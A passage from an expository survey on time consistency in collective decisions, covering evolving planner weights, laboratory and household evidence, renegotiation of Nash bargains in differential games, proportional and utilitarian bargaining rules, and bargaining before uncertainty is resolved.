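Millner and Heal expect most people to side with the consistent planner, because Ada should take responsibility for her spending and Bertha should not suffer for her thrift. They offer two justifications. The first is that Ada may still draw satisfaction from remembering her good years, which a planner who looks only forward would ignore. The second is that the date of the inheritance may matter morally, so that what each sister has enjoyed since then counts. Bertha also has less reason to save if she expects the planner to return.

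A defender of time invariance could reply that Ada at 70 cares about her future as much as she did at 60, and that the formula reduces her weight only because ten years have passed. Today's plan also depends on the date from which the weights start, and for a couple that has pooled its money for decades, it is unclear whether that should be the wedding, the first joint account or the latest windfall. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible as a description of decisions by successive groups of different people, such as the generations that share an oil deposit, but they do not claim that it is then the right standard of welfare.

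### A hotel that its owners never expand

Resetting the weights can leave a group worse off than if it carried out the plan it keeps making. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel owned by Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, and Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3. The hotel earns each of them $3 million a year. In the year they expand it, each pays $1 million and earns nothing. From the following year, each earns $6 million a year. The table shows their discounted payoffs, in millions of dollars, for different waiting times before the expansion.

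| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand immediately, and Bob wants never to expand. Compared with never expanding, expanding immediately gains Alice 2 and loses Bob 2.5. A delay of *k* years reduces her gain to 2 × (2/3)ᵏ and his loss to 2.5 × (1/3)ᵏ. His loss shrinks faster than her gain as the delay grows, and her gain exceeds his loss by the most when the delay is two years.

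Now suppose that the owners' manager maximises the unweighted total afresh every year. Each year the hotel's condition and the table are the same as before, so the best plan is again to expand in two years. The expansion therefore never happens, and the owners end up with 13.5 instead of 14.11. Even a manager who correctly predicts her later choices always prefers to wait, because expanding at once is worth 13, less than expanding at any later date or never expanding.

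Evolving weights solve the problem. After two years, Alice's weight relative to Bob's is (2/3)² to (1/3)², or 4 to 1. Expanding at once is then worth 4 × 11 + 2 = 46, against 45 for waiting another year and 40.5 for never expanding, so the manager expands on time. Bob then loses 2.5 compared with leaving the hotel as it is, so he has good reason to ask for equal weights again.

Before the manager expands the hotel, it looks the same every year, so a rule that depends only on its condition cannot determine when she should expand it. Such a rule is *memoryless* (Bahmani and colleagues call it stationary). The best memoryless rule without randomisation is never to expand. Expanding with a probability of one quarter each year does a little better, with an expected total of 13.67. (The paper gives one quarter as the probability of waiting, but its payoffs yield 13.67 only if one quarter is the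 probability of expanding.) To reach 14.11, the manager has to know how many years have passed, which she also needs to know to calculate the evolving weights.

Bahmani and colleagues extend this to problems with many possible states, uncertain results and any finite number of parties whose payoffs may differ. There is always a best plan that involves no randomisation and depends only on the current state and the number of periods since the start. After some date the plan depends only on the state, because it does what is best for the most patient party and breaks ties in favour of the next most patient. Even if an impatient party has much more at stake in a decision, its discounted stake is smaller than the patient party's when the decision is distant enough.

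This makes the best plan fairly easy to compute. The method of Bahmani and colleagues finds the long-run plan first and then works backwards from the date at which the plan no longer needs the count. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that no two discount factors are extremely close. If two are, the switch to the long-run plan can be exponentially far away. Requiring a memoryless rule lowers the total, as at the hotel, and makes the computation harder. Deciding whether any such rule reaches a given total is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. The problem is NP-hard even for two parties who receive identical payoffs and differ only in patience.

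Other work keeps the weights fixed and looks for a plan that the group will follow anyway, as a sophisticated planner does. Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*, take this approach to a firm whose shareholders discount at different rates. If the firm averages the shareholders' valuations, there is exactly one equilibrium in which it pays out any reserves above a threshold, and in their numerical examples the threshold is higher when more shareholders are patient. If it averages the logarithms of the valuations instead, no such equilibrium exists. Cao and colleagues cite Millner and Heal, and Jackson and Yariv, for the claim that groups without a dictator are generically time-inconsistent, but Millner and Heal argue that this holds only for groups that are also time invariant, as this firm is.

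### Planners in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv tested their predictions on 60 people in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each participant made 38 choices as a planner for a group of three. Participants' earnings depended on another planner's choices, so nobody had a personal stake in their own decisions.

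The experiment used tokens of three colours to represent three periods, because real delays would have mixed the planners' own impatience with the group's. A group member with discount factor δ received 1 cent for a blue token, δ cents for a red one and δ² cents for a grey one. The planners saw the resulting payoffs, which prevented arithmetic errors. In control sessions that used the tokens themselves, participants made choices statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

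In one pair of questions, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second a discount factor of 0.9, while the third received 80 cents whatever the planner chose. The planner first chose between 105 blue tokens and 160 red ones. The blue tokens gave the first two members 105 cents each, and the red ones gave them 32 and 144 cents. The second question moved both options one period later, so the planner chose between 105 red tokens and 160 grey ones. The red tokens gave the first two members 21 and 95 cents, and the grey ones gave them 6 and 130 cents. A planner who maximises the total takes the earlier option in the first question and the later option in the second. More than a third of the participants made both of these choices.

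Over several such pairs, 75 per cent of the participants were present-biased and only one of the 60 made the same choice throughout. The others were future-biased or showed no single pattern. Just under a third of the planners chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

Millner and Heal object that this experiment tested stationarity, since the planners made each choice once and never reconsidered it. To test time consistency, an experimenter would have to let a planner choose between two streams, give the group its first-period payoff, and then ask the planner to choose between the continuations. The objection is strong because a perfectly consistent planner could have given the present-biased answers. Suppose she gives the two members equal weights at first and lets the weights evolve. One period later, the weights are in the ratio 0.2 to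 0.9. The 105 tokens are then immediate and have a weighted value of 115.5, against 136 for the 160 tokens, so she still prefers the later option, as planned. The experiment does show that people who plan for others rarely ignore differences in patience, and that their plans violate stationarity as a result.

### Asking the same question again

Halevy's experiment did put the same choice to people at two dates, but it studied individuals, not groups. The main analysis covered 117 students, who knew that a coin toss would determine whether their earlier or later answer counted. Some might have repeated their earlier answer just to avoid that gamble, which would have made them look consistent. Halevy therefore ran a second version with 59 students who did not know what the later session would contain and were paid only according to their final choice. The results were similar, and in both versions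 stationary answers were a poor predictor of consistency.

Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, did the same with groups. They recruited 60 people at the University of Rennes, divided them into 12 groups of five, and held three sessions four weeks apart. Participants named the amount at an earlier date that they considered as good as €100 at a later date, usually four weeks afterwards. Each group answered the same question for €500, which its members would share equally. Before each group decision, the members saw one another's answers in four anonymous straw polls. They then voted, and the median answer became the group's decision.

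The groups were much more patient than their members. In 81 per cent of the group decisions, but only 42 per cent of the individual ones, the earlier amount was no smaller than the later one, which means there was no discounting. The groups showed no statistically significant departure from stationarity, time invariance or time consistency, but individuals did. The amount individuals named in the second session for a choice four weeks ahead was on average about 3 per cent lower than the amount they named when the choice arrived. Denant-Boèmont and colleagues also calculated the choices of a planner who combined the members' individual answers, and these were inconsistent too.

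This result fits Jackson and Yariv's theorem despite seeming to contradict it. The groups were consistent because they settled on the preferences of their most patient members instead of a compromise. No participant who was impatient in most of their own decisions got what they wanted in more than four of the six group decisions. Even when only two of the five members gave a fully patient answer in the first straw poll, the group ended up with a fully patient answer 36 per cent of the time. The experiment does not establish how often this happens elsewhere. Twelve groups are too few to rule out small inconsistencies, and agreeing not to discount at all is easier over four weeks than over forty years.

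Other studies that Denant-Boèmont and colleagues review also find that groups are more patient than individuals, although two studies found that real couples' joint decisions violated stationarity. In one earlier experiment, groups that had to agree unanimously were more patient than groups that decided by majority.

### What households buy

Couples are a natural place to look for these effects, because spouses often have different time horizons. Jackson and Yariv cite Browning's estimate, from Canadian data, that when a husband is 65, his wife's remaining life expectancy is about 50 per cent longer than his.

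In *Consume now or later*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) examined several years of purchases in a panel of Spanish households. For each household, they tested whether any increasing, concave utility functions and discount rates could make its purchases the best it could afford. Their first model gave the household a single discount rate and a constant balance of power between the spouses. They strongly rejected this model for couples, but it performed much better for people living alone. When they allowed spouses to have slightly different discount rates, they could explain the purchases of 97.2 per cent of the households in their sample. The required difference was smaller for older couples than for younger ones.

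Adams and colleagues concluded that households appear time-inconsistent because spouses differ, not because individuals are inconsistent. Millner and Heal draw a different conclusion from the same figures. The first model requires both stationarity and time invariance, so its failure does not show that couples abandon their plans. In the successful model, the household maximises a fixed weighted sum of the spouses' lifetime utilities, as a consistent group with evolving weights does. On this reading, most of the couples behaved as if they had made a plan at the start and kept to it.

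The evidence for that reading is weaker than the 97.2 per cent figure makes it appear, because the test checks only whether some suitable preferences exist, and a model with two discount rates and two utility functions can fit many different histories. Adams and colleagues also describe an incentive for couples to depart from such a plan. The plan favours the impatient spouse early on and the patient one later, so the impatient spouse may eventually demand a larger share or threaten to leave. They report that a 2007 study by Mazzocco, which made more specific assumptions about preferences, rejected a constant balance of power between spouses.

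## Striking the Nash bargain again at a later date

Parties who discount at the same constant rate can still abandon a joint plan if they chose it by bargaining. Suppose in the first year A and B can carry out a project that gives A a payoff of 1 and B a payoff of −0.2. In the second year they will have a payoff of 1 to divide between them. They do not discount the second year, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

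Let *a* be A's share of the second year's money. With the project, A's total is 1 + *a* and B's is 0.8 − *a*. The Nash product, (1 + *a*)(0.8 − *a*), shrinks as *a* grows, so it is largest at *a* = 0, where it equals 0.8. Without the project, the largest product is 0.25, which they reach by splitting the money equally. They therefore agree to carry out the project and give B all of the money, for totals of 1 for A and 0.8 for B.

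By the second year, A has already benefited from the project and B has already paid for it. A new Nash bargain counts only future gains, so it splits the money equally, bringing A's total to 1.5 and B's to 0.3. B would have done better without the project, because B would have received half of the money anyway. If B foresees the second bargain, B refuses the project, and each ends up with 0.5. Because the agreement can be reopened, A gets only half of what it promised.

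A common discount factor of 0.9 doesn't change the first bargain. B still refuses because it expects 0.25 with the project and 0.45 without it. A smaller version of the project also fails, because B would bear some cost and still get only half the money.

If the parties would still meet later and split the money after failing to agree in the first year, the disagreement point of the first bargain is (0.5, 0.5). The product becomes (0.5 + *a*)(0.3 − *a*), which is again largest at *a* = 0, so they make the same plan and the second bargain still undoes it. The bargaining rule can also include expectations about later bargains, as in the recursive Nash bargaining solution that Sorger proposed in 2006 and that Yeung and Petrosyan cite.

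### How the weights change along the path

Haurie (1976) raised this problem for differential games in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution*. In these games, the parties act continuously and their actions change a state such as a stock of fish. With equal bargaining power, each party's implied weight is 1 divided by its gain over disagreement, which is the payoff still to come minus the payoff from disagreement. The payoff still to come shrinks or grows as the parties collect benefits and incur costs, and the payoff from disagreement changes with the state they have reached.

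It is possible to say exactly how much change the bargain can withstand. Let gᵢ(t) be what party *i* still stands to gain at date *t*, which is its remaining payoff under the plan minus what it would get from that date on without an agreement. The original plan maximises

v₁/g₁(0) + v₂/g₂(0).

Since the parties share a discount factor, Bellman's principle applies to this sum, and the continuation maximises it too. But a fresh bargain uses the weights 1/g₁(t) and 1/g₂(t). If the frontier of feasible payoffs is smooth, only one ratio of weights fits each point on it. The continuation is therefore the new Nash bargain exactly when

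g₁(t)/g₂(t) = g₁(0)/g₂(0).

The parties' remaining gains may shrink, but their ratio has to stay the same if the new bargain is to match the original. In the road crew example, the ratio of Aston's gain to Barrow's falls from 1 to 1/3, and in the project example, A's to B's falls from 1.25 to 0. The party that collects its benefits early has the smaller remaining gain, so its weight rises and it is better off reopening the bargain.

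A new bargain can select a different outcome if the disagreement payoffs have changed, even if nobody has received anything yet. Jie gives an example in *Dynamic Nash Bargaining Solution for Two-stage Network Games*. Three players first form links and then choose actions, and all payoffs arrive at the end. Before the links exist, any two players can isolate the third, so each player's disagreement payoff is 0. The available outcome with the largest product of gains is (9, 3, 4), with a product of 108, and the players form the network that makes it possible. If they can no longer break their links, each can secure 2 whatever the others do. The gains from (9, 3, 4) are then 7, 1 and 2, with a product of 14. Another outcome, (6, 4, 4), has gains of 4, 2 and 2 and a product of 16, so a new bargain selects it.

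If the players can still break their links at the second stage, their disagreement payoffs remain at 0 and they reach the same bargain. Settling on one network has removed some options by then, but this does not change the result. One of the defining properties of Nash's rule that Kıbrıs (2008) lists in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* is *contraction independence*: removing options the parties did not choose leaves their choice unchanged. Jie concludes that the bargain is always inconsistent when links are permanent, but the argument shows only that the disagreement payoffs change, and a small enough change might not alter the outcome.

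### Re-bargaining and walking out

Hoof (2020), in *Essays on Cooperation in Differential Games*, credits Haurie with observing that the parties to a Nash bargain may choose a different path if they negotiate again, and that one of them may come to prefer no agreement at all. In the project example, only renegotiation is a threat, because A gets nothing in the second year whether the original plan continues or A walks out.

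An exchange of favours breaks down more easily. Suppose B can do A a favour in the first year that lowers B's payoff by 0.2 and raises A's by 1, and A can do the same for B in the second year. The Nash bargain at the start is to do both favours, which gives each party 0.8. In the second year, A can only lose 0.2 by continuing, so it prefers to leave. The Nash rule never gives a party less than its disagreement payoff, so whenever a party would rather leave than continue, a new Nash bargain also departs from the plan.

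Under other rules, a party can want to leave even though the planner is time consistent. A planner who maximises the unweighted total will still want A to return the favour in the second year, because it creates 0.8 of net benefit, but A will want to leave. Marín-Solano notes that joint maximisation carries this risk in general. In *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, Petrosyan and Yeung show that a party may want to leave later even if a weighted sum is chosen so that everyone gains at the outset, and they propose a schedule of payments to prevent this.

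Early work on cooperation over time assumed that agreements were binding. The 2007 tutorial version of *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* rejects this assumption, partly because spouses, business partners and countries regularly go to court over agreements they have made. Researchers have therefore looked for agreements that nobody wants to leave, and they distinguish a weaker and a stronger form of this property.

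Let Vᵢ(x) be party *i*'s remaining payoff under the agreement when the state is *x*, and Wᵢ(x) its payoff from then on without cooperation. Dynamic individual rationality requires Vᵢ(x) ≥ Wᵢ(x) for every party at each state along the planned path. An agreement is *agreeable* if the inequality holds at every state the parties could reach, including those they reach only by departing from the plan. Marín-Solano traces this stronger notion to Kaitala and Pohjola's *Economic Development and Agreeable Redistribution in Capitalism* (1990).

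A fishing agreement might meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. Suppose the planned catch is 30 tonnes a year, of which B gets a fixed 10 and A gets the rest, and each would catch 8 without an agreement. If both have kept to the agreement, both prefer to stay in it. But if earlier overfishing has cut the catch to 15, A gets only 5, and leaves if it could catch 6 alone.

Kaitala and Pohjola studied workers, who control redistribution, and capitalists, who control investment. In *Efficient Game-Equilibrium Growth and Redistribution in a Capitalist Economy*, a working paper on the same model, the efficient outcomes hold down consumption at first so that the economy can grow as fast as possible, and later transfer income from the rich to the poor. The capitalists must therefore expect to give up income after growth has made them richer. Threats to stop cooperating sustain the arrangement,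 and the players' strategies must depend on the others' past actions.

Sometimes no choice of constant weights will keep everyone in an agreement. Hoof examines two firms that compete for customers by advertising and could both save money by advertising less. No constant pair of weights gives an agreement that both firms prefer at every division of the market. Hoof then sets each firm's weight equal to its rival's market share, so that a firm counts for more when it has fewer customers. This agreement benefits both firms at every division. But its weights depend on the state, so the planner's criterion is no longer the fixed sum for which Bellman's principle guarantees consistency.

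### Problems in which the bargain lasts

For some problems the Nash bargain is time-consistent without any special arrangement, because the ratio of the parties' remaining gains stays constant. The best-known cases are *linear-state games*, in which payoffs and the state's rate of change are linear in the state. *Agreeability and time consistency in linear-state differential games* (Jørgensen, Martín-Herrán and Zaccour, 2003) analyses when parties in such games do at least as well by cooperating as by not cooperating, and uses pollution as an example.

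Marín-Solano uses a similar pollution model. Suppose two countries value a year's emissions E at ln E, and each unit of accumulated pollution does 0.1 of damage a year to the first country and 0.2 to the second. Pollution decays at 5 per cent a year and both countries discount at 5 per cent, so the damage from a unit emitted today has a present value of 0.1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 1 for the first country and 2 for the second. Acting alone, each country emits until the benefit of one more unit, 1/E, equals the damage that unit does to it. The first emits 1 unit a year and the second half a unit.

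Under the Nash bargain, the two countries emit about 0.59 and 0.20. Counting the lasting damage from each year's emissions, the agreement is worth about 0.18 a year to the first country and 0.52 to the second. Suppose they bargain again after thirty years. The pollution already in the air will do the same harm whether or not they reach an agreement, so that harm cancels when they subtract their disagreement payoffs. The horizon is infinite, so the remaining time is as long as before. Their gains are again 0.18 and 0.52, and they choose the same emissions.

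Neither country wants to leave at any level of pollution, so the agreement is agreeable as well. In games like this one, an agreement that satisfies dynamic individual rationality along its planned path is always agreeable, because each party's gain is the same in every state. A country that loses from an agreement therefore loses from the start. A planner who maximised the unweighted total would set both countries' emissions at one third, which would leave the first country 0.27 a year worse off than with no agreement.

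Hoof (2020), in *On a class of linear-state differential games*, proves a result that extends beyond Nash's rule. In a class of these games, if the parties choose only among constant actions, any bargaining solution that benefits everyone at the start continues to do so and survives renegotiation. The restriction to constant actions matters because a plan that rewarded one party early and the other late would make the remaining gains uneven. It excludes nothing useful in the pollution example, where every efficient plan has constant emissions. The assumption that each unit of pollution does the same harm regardless of how much has accumulated is more restrictive. Without it, past emissions would affect what the countries gain by cooperating.

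The bargain can stay time-consistent even when the gains vary with the state, provided they all vary in the same proportion. Marín-Solano also studies games in which payoffs depend on the squares of the state and the actions. In these games each party's gain is a constant times the square of the state, so the ratio of the gains does not change. *Sustainability of Cooperation Overtime in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2003) derives conditions for lasting cooperation in games of this type and connects them with a fair division of the surplus.

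Hoof finds a similar result for parties who share a cake, each eating a fixed fraction of what is left at any moment. Among the agreements that benefit everyone initially, the ones that last are those that maximise a linearly homogeneous function, meaning one that doubles when all its arguments double. If a smaller cake reduces every gain in the same proportion, such a function still ranks the possible fractions in the same order. The square root of the two-party Nash product has this property, but a rule that guarantees one party a fixed gain before dividing the rest does not, because the guarantee takes up a larger share of a smaller cake. Hoof compares the cake with the linear-state games and suggests that fewer bargaining solutions last as the game becomes more complex, although two kinds of game are limited evidence for a general pattern.

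### Bargaining in stages under other rules

The parties might try to avoid the inconsistency by changing the bargaining rule. Kıbrıs defines the *Kalai–Smorodinsky rule* using each party's aspiration payoff, the most it could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. The rule divides the gains in proportion to the parties' highest possible gains. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) characterises rules that divide gains in a proportion fixed beforehand, such as equally or two to one.

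Kalai's axiom of *step-by-step negotiations* concerns two bargaining problems that have the same disagreement point, where every option in the smaller problem is also available in the larger one. As stated in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012), the axiom requires that if the parties solve the smaller problem first and use its solution as the disagreement point for the larger one, they reach the same outcome as if they had solved the larger problem directly. A proportional rule satisfies it because both steps move in the same direction from the original disagreement point.

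A two-year example shows what this does and does not protect. In the first year, A and B can share a job in any proportion, and the whole job is worth 4 to A or 2 to B. In the second year, they divide 6 between them, and each unit one gives up adds a unit to the other's share. Both get 0 if they disagree, and neither discounts the second year. The table shows the totals for A and B under four procedures.

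| Rule | One bargain over both years | First-year deal kept as a fallback | First-year deal carried out | Original plan followed, then a fresh bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5, 5 | 5.5, 4.5 | 5, 4 | 7, 3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5.56, 4.44 | 5.77, 4.23 | 5, 4 | 7, 3 |
| Equal gains | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4.33, 4.33 | 7, 3 |

A single bargain over both years gives the whole job to A, who values it more, and compensates B from the second year's money. In the fallback procedure, the parties first agree on the job alone, and use this agreement only as the disagreement point when they bargain over both years. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the first agreement would give A 2 and B 1. B does worse under both rules than in the single bargain, even though B's fallback has risen from 0 to 1. Under equal gains, each party's fallback is 1.33 and the final outcome does not change.

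Rachmilevitch uses this advantage to characterise proportional rules. Under these rules, parties who do not yet know whether more options will become available can improve everyone's fallback in the meantime without affecting the final agreement. Under Nash's rule, B would have a reason to refuse the improved fallback. In a later paper, Rachmilevitch shows that only two rules satisfy a weaker form of the step-by-step axiom together with several standard axioms. One gives the parties equal gains, and the other maximises the unweighted total without putting anyone below the disagreement point.

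The protection ends once the parties start carrying out a deal. If they carry out the first-year agreement on the job, B has done some work that A valued more, and they cannot recover the difference. The equal-gains rule then gives them 4.33 each instead of 5. If they follow the original plan, A receives the whole job in the first year, and a fresh bargain under any of the three rules divides the second year's money equally, so B gets 3. Kalai's axiom does not cover this case, because the equal-gains rule would not give A the whole job if it were applied to the first year alone. An equal-gains plan is consistent under repeated bargaining only if the parties' remaining gains are equal at every date, which is often wasteful or impossible.

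Maximising a weighted sum of the payoffs with fixed weights avoids this problem. If B's payoff has between one and two times the weight of A's, the sum is largest when A gets the whole job and B gets all of the money. A's total is then 4 and B's is 6, and the same weights give the same division a year later. But the outcome depends heavily on the weights. If B's payoff counts for slightly less than A's, A gets everything, and if the two payoffs count equally, the sum does not determine how to divide the money. Diminishing returns to money would make the outcome less extreme, but the weights would still have to come from a source other than a fresh bargain.

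Both fixed weights and fixed proportions also require comparing one party's payoffs with another's. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do not assume that payoffs can be compared in this way. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. If the Union's payoff is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*, all three rules set the tariff at one half. Doubling the Union's payoff scale, which changes none of its preferences, leaves the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs at one half. The equal-gains rule raises the tariff to two thirds, because the Union now appears to gain more from any agreement.

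The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps this independence from scale but gives up contraction independence, so a plan can change merely because an unused option has expired. In the table's example, A could get a total of at most 10 and B at most 8, and the rule divides their gains in that ratio. If A could no longer get more than 8, the rule would give them 5 each, although its original outcome was already within that limit. The Nash bargain would stay at 5 each. Under both rules, the outcome can still depend on when the parties bargain, a problem that also arises when they can meet either before or after a coin toss.

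The difference between the rules disappears if the parties negotiate in very small steps. O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, describe negotiations in which the set of possible agreements grows continuously as the parties take up more issues. Each interim agreement becomes the starting point for the next. Over a very small step the frontier is nearly a straight line, and on a straight frontier the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both choose the midpoint between the parties' best outcomes. Let f(x) be the time at which the payoffs *x* first become efficient. With *n* parties, the limiting path satisfies

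dxᵢ/dt = 1/(n ∂f/∂xᵢ).

Each party thus receives 1/*n* of what it would gain by taking the whole of the next small step. The path is consistent in that restarting the same agenda from any agreement along it gives the same path. O'Neill and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than Kalai's requirement, which applies to every smaller problem the parties might have solved first. The path also depends only on how each party ranks outcomes, so even a nonlinear change in a payoff scale has no effect. The order of the issues matters because each step divides the gains at the rate of exchange that holds at that point. Two agendas that end with the same options can therefore lead to different agreements, and a party that controls the agenda can influence the result even if everyone applies the same rule at every step.

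## Bargains struck before uncertainty is resolved

When chance affects what an agreement can yield, the parties may strike a different bargain before the chance event than after it. Suppose a coin toss determines which payoffs A and B can reach by agreement. On heads, they can reach any pair on the line between (4, 0) and (0, 1), with A's payoff first. On tails, they can reach any pair on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 4). Both get 0 if they fail to agree.

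If they bargain after the toss, Nash's rule gives the midpoint of the line of feasible payoffs, which is (2, 0.5) after heads and (0.5, 2) after tails, so each expects 1.25. If they bargain before the toss, they can agree that whoever has more to gain takes everything, so A gets 4 on heads and B gets 4 on tails. Each then expects 2, and no other plan gives a larger product of expected payoffs.

If the coin lands heads, this plan leaves B with nothing. A new Nash bargain would give B 0.5 and lower A's payoff by 2. B risks nothing by demanding one, because B gets 0 with or without the old deal. B can't justify the demand as a response to news, since the plan already provided for heads. If both parties expect the loser of the toss to reopen the deal, its expected value to each of them before the toss is only 1.25.

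### The timing effect

Let S and T be the sets of payoffs available after heads and after tails, and let *p* be the probability of heads. Before the toss, the parties choose from the set of expected payoffs, pS + (1 − p)T. A bargaining rule F is *linear* if

F(pS + (1 − p)T) = pF(S) + (1 − p)F(T),

which means that the parties expect the same payoffs whether they bargain before or after the toss. A rule is *concave* if the left-hand side is at least as large as the right for every party, so that nobody ever does better by waiting.

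In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that a linear rule that always selects an efficient outcome must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of payoffs with fixed weights. He also proved that a concave rule that is efficient and satisfies contraction independence must be either utilitarian or egalitarian (here, one of the proportional rules).

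Nash's rule is efficient and satisfies contraction independence but belongs to neither family, so by Myerson's second theorem there must be cases in which a party prefers to wait. Suppose a fair coin toss determines what the parties can agree on. On heads they divide 2, and on tails an agreement brings 1 to A and nothing to B. If they bargain after the toss, Nash's rule splits the 2 equally on heads, so A expects 1 and B expects 0.5. If they bargain before it, the rule gives B 1.5 of the 2 on heads to offset A's advantage on tails. Each then expects 0.75, so A would rather wait. A also prefers to wait under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives A an expected 0.9 if they bargain before the toss and 1 if they bargain after it.

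Perles and Maschler (1981), in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, looked for a rule under which parties would always prefer to agree immediately. Two points start at opposite ends of the frontier and move toward each other at speeds that keep √|dx·dy| equal for both, where dx and dy are the changes in A's and B's payoffs over a short step. The parties agree on the payoffs at which the points meet. In the last example this gives A an expected 1 and B 0.5 at either date, so A has no reason to delay. Since the rule is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, it cannot satisfy contraction independence. It also works only for two parties, and *Non-existence of super-additive solutions for 3-person games* (1982) proves that no rule for three parties satisfies the same axioms.

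A rule can make people want to agree early without making them want to keep the agreement. The table applies five rules to the original coin toss.

| Rule | Each party's expected payoff, bargaining after the toss | Each party's expected payoff, bargaining before it | B's payoff from a new bargain after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Perles–Maschler | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
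| Equal gains | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Unweighted sum | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Under all five rules, the early plan gives B nothing after heads. The equal-gains rule produces the largest gain from agreeing early, but also gives B the most to gain by reopening the deal. Only the unweighted sum selects the same outcome after the toss as before it. For a rule to do this in general, it has to be linear, and by Myerson's first theorem the only such rules maximise a sum of utilities with fixed weights.

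### A fixed rate of exchange

Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion on the forum LessWrong, starting from efficiency alone. Two people know that they will face one of several bargaining problems, and they know the probability of each. Armstrong argued that an agreement covering all the problems is efficient only if it maximises

U₁ + μU₂

in every one of them, where μ is a fixed rate of exchange between the two utilities. An efficient plan, like any efficient choice from a convex set, maximises the expected value of such a sum for some μ. If another outcome in one of the problems had a larger sum at that rate, the parties could substitute it there and raise the total, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, a plan that maximises the sum in every problem with the same positive μ is efficient, because nothing else could make both people better off without raising the sum.

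In the coin toss, any μ between ¼ and 4 gives everything to A on heads and to B on tails. The two Nash bargains struck after the toss correspond to different rates. B's payoff counts four times as much as A's after heads and a quarter as much after tails. Each bargain is efficient once the parties know how the coin fell, but together the bargains give each party an expected payoff 0.75 lower than any single μ in that range would.

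Armstrong also applied the argument to a series of independent problems. It would fail if the parties bargained first over a left shoe and then over the matching right one, because the value of the right shoe depends on who won the left.

Some commenters objected that new information might justify a new bargain. They accepted that parties should use it to choose better actions, but asked why it should not also change their view of what is fair. People agree on standards of fairness so that they can cooperate despite different aims. If one party has nothing more to gain, its only remaining reason to cooperate is a commitment it made when it knew less.

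The objection is persuasive for events that nobody foresaw, or when the parties first meet after the toss and one of them appeals to a deal they would have made. It is weaker when they actually agreed beforehand. B gave up everything on heads in exchange for 4 on tails, and would have expected A to honour that. But this gives B a reason to keep the deal only if B cares about having agreed to it, or if something enforces it.

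To fix the rate, the parties also have to choose it. Armstrong accepted that they would have to bargain over μ once, perhaps by Nash's rule. They cannot just add up the utilities they report, because each could gain influence by scaling up its own, as *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* points out. The usual remedy is to divide each party's gain by the largest gain it could get, then maximise the sum. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, derives this *relative utilitarian* rule from standard axioms and the requirement that nobody can gain or lose by randomising over different actions.

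*Essays on Uncertainty in Public Economics and Cooperative Bargaining* (Baris, 2012) shows that the relative utilitarian rule is linear across problems in which each party's largest possible gain is the same. The coin toss does not meet this condition. After heads, the rule divides A's payoff by 4 and B's by 1, so every point on the line has the same score and the rule does not single one out.

An example that Baris uses to motivate the relative utilitarian rule has the same difficulty. Two travellers in a desert find 10 gallons of water. One has a nine-gallon container. The other has a one-gallon bottle and a two-gallon container that spills a gallon for every gallon it holds. The rule gives five gallons to the first traveller and three to the second, and the remaining two are spilled. If each was equally likely to end up with the nine-gallon container, each could expect four gallons. If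 they had agreed in advance to fill that container and the bottle, one would have nine gallons and the other one, so each could have expected five. If they value every gallon equally, they should set their utility scales before they know who has which container and not change them afterwards.

Armstrong's follow-up, *Gains from trade*, proposes setting the scales by how much each party would give up to control the other. If a creature owns one leaf and could gain a galaxy's resources, its utility is divided by that enormous gain and so counts for very little. The resulting weights reflect the parties' power, which may help them agree but doesn't make the agreement fair.

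### Settling before the news arrives

Parties can avoid later disputes by settling early and paying out at once, if what they are dividing allows it. *Embedded Nash Bargaining* (Lippman and McCardle, 2012) analyses this with a decision tree in which the parties may bargain before each chance event. If they fail to agree, they pay to learn its outcome and can then bargain again. Solving the tree backwards makes the value of a later bargain, less the cost of reaching it, the disagreement point of the earlier one. Lippman and McCardle first used the method for the contested estate of Larry Hillblom, a founder of DHL.

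In one numerical example, two litigants claim an asset worth $1,000,000. There is a 20 per cent chance that pre-trial discovery will favour the first litigant and raise her expected share at trial to $825,000. Otherwise her expected share falls to $300,000. Discovery costs her $1,000 and her opponent $1,200. A trial costs her a further $10,000 and her opponent a further $15,000.

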